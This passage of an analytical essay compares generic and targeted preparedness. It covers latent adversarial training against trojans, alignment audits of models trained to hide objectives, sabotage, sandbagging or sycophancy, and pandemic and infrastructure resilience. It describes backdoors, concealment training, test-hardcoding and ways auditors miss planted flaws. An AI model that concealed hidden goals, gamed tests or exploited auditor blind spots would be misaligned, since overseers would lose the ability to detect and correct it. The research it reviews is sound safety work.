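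Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which applies random combinations of simple edits to the training pictures and is not designed against any particular attack. It raised the average score of an otherwise undefended classifier from 13.2 to 23.2, and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 94.2 to 95.1 per cent. This generic measure did much less against the withheld attacks than the best targeted training did.

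Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to make adversarial training more generic. A neural network processes a picture in stages. Let f(x) be the network's internal description of picture x partway through, and let g turn that description into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the small change δ to the picture that most damages the answer, g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training applies δ to the internal description instead, and searches for the change that most damages g(f(x) + δ). The hope is that many different inputs cause trouble by producing similar internal states, so training against those states might protect the network from inputs that nobody has thought of.

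The researchers implanted eight backdoors, also called trojans, in an image classifier, with triggers such as a small patch added to a picture. They then used each method to train the classifier further on pictures without the triggers. They tested it on the trojans and on 18 attacks from an expanded version of Kang's collection, after removing two attacks that were too similar to those used in training.

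The researchers measured how well each method combined robustness with accuracy on ordinary inputs. Latent training improved this measure by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did on the withheld attacks, and also on the four trojans triggered by a patch. Its advantage was only 1.5 per cent on the four trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture, and about 1 per cent on a program that detects descriptions of injuries in text. When the researchers tried to remove trojans from a language model, Llama 2, latent training did better with one set of training data and worse with another, even though the trojans were the same.

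Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the withheld attacks than before. With some settings, every method tested, including latent training, made a trojan in the language model more entrenched. In these cases b was negative, a possibility the previous section allowed for.

The 68 per cent figure may also be too optimistic for real use. Casper and colleagues chose which stage of the network to disturb by trying several and looking for high accuracy and robustness, and they say the method is sensitive to this choice. A developer facing a failure nobody has thought of would have no robustness score to guide it.

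*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version of the method that directs the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. That may well make it more effective against those behaviours, but it also makes the method less generic.

### Audits for a flaw nobody has disclosed

Unlike the image experiments, which test whether a defence stops a failure, some experiments test whether investigators can find one. Researchers train a model to have a flaw, then ask people or AI agents to look for it without telling them what it is.

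Anthropic ran an influential test of this kind in 2025. Samuel Marks and his colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found it. But people can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. There are also too few expert auditors to fill many teams.

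Researchers at Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If someone could always recognise the right answer, four independent attempts would do about as well (1 − 0.87⁴ is 43 per cent). So the copies probably tended to miss the same things, or else the right answer got lost among the wrong ones. The researchers had developed the agent on the same model they tested it on, so it might do worse on others.

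A second agent, which held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Because ten behaviours is a small sample, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent, even for flaws of the same kind.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available language model. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of instilling it, through example conversations or through documents that described it, with two methods of training the model not to confess.

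The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many passages of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
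| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| A method of altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked because the second AI supplied variety. When the agent had to think of the passages, conversations or opening words itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent with chat alone rarely noticed this. When the second AI got the model to write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found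 the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Petri looks for worrying behaviour in general, but its standard scenarios contain a hidden assumption, because they mostly give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage. With Petri's reports, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 attempts that a model deferred to users who were wrong, up from 17 without them. But it noticed an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60. Agents that read the reports questioned the model roughly a third as often as other agents, and many of their questions were about ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation.

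The agent's success also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged across the tools, it identified 51.3 per cent of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It identified 22.2 per cent in the hardest group, which had learned them from examples and had the stronger training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so an auditor who knew exactly which flaws to expect could still badly misjudge the chance of finding them.

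Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. Working with an automated agent, he classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The test was easy in some ways, because the auditor knew he was looking for sabotage and the researchers had not trained the models to hide it. Concealment makes auditing much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that a team looking for models that hid their abilities classified one of five correctly at first and two of five later, though they warn that their experiment is too small to give reliable rates.

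In several of the failed audits, the investigating agents had the evidence but did not see what it meant. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. A tool that examined the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. In the sabotage audit, the automated agent correctly flagged individual acts of sabotage but left them out of its overall summary for two of the three saboteurs.

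So a generic search still depends on someone thinking of the right explanation. What economists call unawareness affects auditors as well as developers, since an auditor who has never thought of a flaw may not recognise it even when she sees the evidence. More capable agents may be better at thinking of the right explanation, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that they may also use their tools better.

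### What a planted flaw can measure

These audits partly resolve the dilemma that no measure can be both generic and checkable. The people who plant a flaw know exactly what it is, so they can tell whether the audit succeeded, but the auditors are not told and cannot build their method around it. The audit is therefore generic for the auditors and still has a success rate, which is a strong answer to the charge that generic measures are too vague to evaluate. If some of the models have no planted flaw, as in the sabotage audit, it also has a false-alarm rate.

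Testing audits on planted flaws is a weaker answer to the charge of hidden assumptions, because someone had to think of each flaw in order to plant it. The success rate therefore does not show how well an audit would find flaws that nobody would have thought to plant. A human overseer's hit rate has the same gap.

Researchers can narrow this gap by keeping the people who plant flaws apart from the people who design the tools. *AuditBench* does this imperfectly, since its makers refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Researchers can also vary how the flaws arise, as well as what they are. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed gradually in ordinary training, because the kind of narrow training they used leaves readable traces inside a model.

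Audits of real models look for flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its broad search of Claude 4 found the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a tendency to drift into mystical language in long conversations. This shows that a generic search can find an unplanted behaviour, but it does not provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many others the search missed.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

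A developer that cannot find every flaw might still train a model so that its good behaviour extends to situations nobody has tested. The evidence from 2026 on whether this works is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report some of the most encouraging results. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' rate of misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a separate test, where they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test, but not in separate audits.

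That last result resembles what Kang and colleagues found with images, where the heaviest training against a familiar attack gave the best scores on that attack but worse protection from others. In both experiments, a developer who looked only at the familiar test would have chosen the wrong training. The difference in Kutasov's experiment may be because giving good advice requires a model to learn reasons, which apply to more situations than memorised responses do.

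Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), which says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results are compatible with this, because "often" allows for exceptions and advice about dilemmas may be one. But it is a reason not to assume that the next broad training will carry over just because that one did. A developer would have to test each kind of training on situations unlike the ones it used, and even those tests would cover only situations that somebody had thought of.

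Meanwhile, work that targets specific failures is becoming much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers on small, openly available models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained the models autonomously to improve their scores on several public benchmarks.

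These agents could work quickly because each failure came with a benchmark that measured their success. Nobody can write a benchmark for a failure they have never thought of, so the result is good evidence for targeted measures but little evidence about transfer. Better scores on ten benchmarks might come with better behaviour elsewhere, as in Kutasov's experiment, or with worse protection, as in Kang's.

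Cheap targeted work also makes generic audits more valuable, because each new flaw an audit finds can become a benchmark for the automated researchers to work on. This will help only if auditors find the flaw before it does irreversible damage.

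## General preparedness outside AI and how it fared

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model must already have thought of it, so real disasters are a harder test of general preparedness. People in other fields have spent longer preparing for disasters they cannot describe. Engineers have tried to list what makes infrastructure resilient to any threat, and health experts scored every country's readiness for outbreaks shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic.

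### Resilience without a named threat

In *Threat-agnostic resilience*, Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues (2025) argue that operators of power grids, railways and water systems should focus on the qualities of their systems instead of on particular hazards. They define threat-agnostic resilience as a system's ability to maintain its critical functions whatever the threat, base it on five characteristics, and suggest ways to score each one.

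| Characteristic | Meaning | One way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Engineers can separate, replace and recombine the parts | Modularity index: higher if links are dense within modules and sparse between them |
| Distributedness | Many sites share the functions and the control | Centrality: lower if the system depends less on a few sites |
| Redundancy | Critical parts have backups | Redundancy ratio: spare components divided by all components |
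| Diversity | The system uses different kinds of components and methods | Shannon index: higher if there are more kinds, in more equal shares |
| Plasticity | The system can change its structure or behaviour | Reconfigurability index: higher if there are more possible arrangements and switching is quick and cheap |

Most of these scores answer the vagueness charge well. If 20 of a grid's 100 components are spares, its redundancy ratio is 0.2, and an inspector can count them. The Shannon index is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of kind i. A region that gets all its electricity from gas scores 0, and one that gets a quarter each from gas, wind, solar and hydropower scores 1.39. Plasticity is harder to score, and Trump and colleagues think qualitative judgement will often remain crucial.

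However, Trump and colleagues admit that static measures of structure may not capture how the parts of a system depend on one another during a disruption. In 2021, extreme cold in Texas disrupted both the gas supply and the power stations, each of which depended on the other. The Shannon index measures how varied the power stations are, but not whether one cold spell can stop several kinds at once. Layered AI safeguards have the same weakness if they share a cause of failure. The framework also lacks evidence of its own, because Trump and colleagues used no data to draw their curves of how systems with each characteristic would recover from a disruption.

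They therefore call for stress tests as well as scores. Planners would simulate random failures, but also heatwaves, floods, droughts and "predefined threat scenarios", which are specific threats. Even a simulation of random failures assumes that every site is equally likely to fail. If 100 towns get their water from one pumping station and one of the 101 sites fails at random, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that every town loses its water, but a saboteur would choose the pumping station.

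Engineers could avoid this assumption by testing every combination of failures. With 100 components, there are 4,950 ways to lose two, which a computer can easily check. But there are about 17 trillion ways to lose ten, so engineers have to choose which to simulate, most naturally by asking what a flood or an attacker would destroy together. They therefore consider specific threats mainly when testing large failures. Even then, one simulation can cover many causes. A grid that can run without its two largest power stations will keep running whether a storm or a software bug shuts them down, as long as nothing else fails.

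### A score published just before a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index gave researchers a rare chance to compare a general measure of preparedness with how countries then fared in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and its partners published the first edition in October 2019. They used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic weaknesses. The overall score was not specific to any one disease. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

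Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom did well in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to World Health Organization estimates in *From disease- to people-centred pandemic management*, deaths in 2020 and 2021 averaged 15.1 per cent above the expected number in the United States and 12.0 per cent above in the United Kingdom. In Japan, which has a much older population, deaths were 0.7 per cent below the expected number.

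Early studies suggested that these two countries were not exceptions. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites several that found either no relationship between the index and Covid outcomes or worse outcomes in countries rated better prepared.

Part of the explanation is timing, because researchers who studied the same countries a year apart could have reached opposite conclusions about the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with Covid death rates in the United Kingdom and the major countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, the correlation was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

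Official death counts also make unprepared countries look better, because these countries test fewer people and record fewer causes of death. Suppose Covid kills 1,000 people per million in a well-prepared country, which records 900 of those deaths, and 2,000 per million in a poorly prepared one, which records 200. The well-prepared country appears to have a death rate 4.5 times as high, when its true rate is half as high. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* confirms that countries with higher preparedness scores recorded their Covid deaths more completely. Many researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, which *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) defines as the increase in deaths from all causes over the expected number.

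### The reanalysis

Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. They also had to allow for age, because Covid is much more dangerous to old people and richer countries tend to have more of them. For each country they calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ uᵢ · pᵢ,

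where pᵢ is the number of people in age group i in that country and uᵢ is the Covid death rate for that age group in the United States. A ratio of 1 means that the country had as many deaths as it would have had at American rates.

For example, suppose the American death rate is 0.05 per cent for people under 65 and 1 per cent for everyone else. At those rates, a country of 100 million people, 20 million of them 65 or older, would expect 240,000 deaths. A country of the same size with only 3 million older people would expect 78,500. If each has 120,000 excess deaths, their crude excess death rates are identical, but their ratios of excess to expected deaths are 0.5 and about 1.5.

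The correlation between index scores and excess mortality was 0.11 before the adjustment for age, which could easily be due to chance, and −0.39 after it. When the researchers also adjusted for national income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. A country with 20 more points would have a ratio about 0.84 lower, which is a large difference when the world average is 1.79. But a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic. The 2019 edition gave nearly identical results, so hindsight in the scoring does not explain the finding.

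The choice of death estimates matters more. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those from the WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. In countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths, and cite post-mortem studies in Africa that found about ten times as many Covid deaths as the official counts. Their argument is reasonable, but many poor countries lack the records to settle it, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. If IHME's model tends to predict more deaths where institutions are weak, it may have produced some of the correlation. Three of the paper's eight authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

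The evidence that preparedness went with more deaths is weak, because it came from unadjusted comparisons and none of the three sets of estimates clearly supports it after adjustment for age and income. The finding that preparedness went with fewer deaths is better supported, but it depends on IHME's estimates being more accurate than the others.

The risk environment category was more strongly associated with lower mortality than the index as a whole. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59, compared with −0.21 to −0.34 for the other five categories. It was also the only category still associated with lower mortality under the WHO's and *The Economist*'s estimates. One of its components, a measure of how effectively a country is governed, had a correlation of −0.60. Rehearsing response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, which could be due to chance.

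The United States fits this pattern. It had the highest overall score, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 30th for risk environment and 41st for its mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans, not a prediction of how well a country will use them.

This evidence only partly supports generic measures. The category least related to disease was the most strongly correlated with survival, which suggests that very general strengths can help against a new danger. But a correlation across countries does not show that improving a government would have saved lives, and a country can't easily adopt effective government as a safety measure before the next emergency.

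### Britain's plan for influenza

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives a more specific explanation for the United Kingdom's failure, concluding that the country prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only UK-wide pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, a belief summed up in the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything".

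The government's 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease.

| | Pandemic influenza | Another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other people harmed | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of countermeasures | Not included | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

The second scenario drew on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which, like Covid, was caused by a coronavirus. Planners had considered a huge outbreak without countermeasures and a small one that contact tracing would control. They had no scenario for a new disease like Covid, which reached pandemic scale and called for contact tracing at that scale.

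Some of the 2011 strategy carried over, such as its advice to wash hands, cover coughs, stay at home and reduce close contact, all of which help against many respiratory infections. The strategy did not provide for mass contact tracing, large-scale quarantine, border screening or a lockdown, and it kept legal coercion as a last resort. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an entire population at home for months.

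The strategy left out large-scale containment because it assumed that containment would almost certainly fail, both in the country where a new virus emerged and once the virus reached Britain. It also expected local measures against the spread to have little success and warned against relying on them to gain time. If a virus can't be contained, it makes sense to advise people on hygiene and prepare hospitals for a surge of patients, but not to build a large contact-tracing system.

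Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid arrived, told the Inquiry that this doctrine was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in criticising a strategy he had inherited, though he had also been responsible for it since 2018. Hallett also treats the neglect of prevention and the focus on influenza as separate flaws. A plan to contain influenza might have worked much better against Covid, even though it targeted the wrong virus. The government's error was therefore to depend on a feature of its threat model that it had not examined closely enough, not simply to have a threat model.

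Other parts of the strategy were vague. One of its principles was proportionality, meaning a response "no more and no less than that necessary in relation to the known risks". Hallett found that the strategy's table of proportionate responses described mild, moderate and severe outbreaks in terms too vague to be useful.

Some of the failure had nothing to do with either charge. Official risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan and never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed. The government had also run a pandemic exercise in 2016 but had completed only eight of the 22 resulting recommendations by June 2020, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. When Covid arrived, ministers effectively abandoned the strategy instead of adapting it, so the pandemic never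 properly tested it.

Hallett rejects the claim that nobody could have foreseen Covid. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already caused deadly outbreaks. Experts also use the term "Disease X" for an unknown pathogen that could cause a pandemic. This is a catch-all in the sense used earlier, and it does little good unless somebody builds something to prepare for it.

She recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios, holding a national exercise at least every three years, and using outsiders to challenge official thinking. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that nobody can prepare a specific response for every eventuality, but some generic capabilities are important in all of them. A testing system that can expand quickly is one example. Officials can measure how many tests it processes in a day without knowing which virus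 will come next, but it will help only if laboratories can develop a test for that virus.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Covid was a new disease of a familiar kind. Doctors had seen several influenza pandemics in the previous century and knew that such diseases spread through contact between people. Covid should therefore have been a relatively easy test of general preparedness. Britain's adaptable plan still failed, which is a reason to doubt that AI safeguards will transfer to very different failures. The better results in the reanalysis are weaker evidence about AI, because a new AI failure may have much less in common with earlier ones than Covid had with SARS.

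Natural selection favours viral variants that escape immunity, but a virus cannot read a government's strategy and look for gaps in it. A human attacker can do this, and a capable AI model that schemes against its developers might too. Against such an opponent, a country's weakest point may matter more than its average level of preparedness. Comparing national death rates cannot show how well a defence would hold up against an intelligent adversary searching for that point.

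The comparison is closer for accidents. If a faulty AI system disabled many hospitals' computers at once, spare capacity and a government that could organise help would be useful for much the same reasons as in a pandemic. This gives some support to the societal resilience that Kapoor and his co-authors favour, but less support to the idea that it would protect against the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and Douglas describe, in which governments stop depending on their citizens. An effective government saves lives in an emergency if it tries to, and in that scenario people would be losing their power to make it try.
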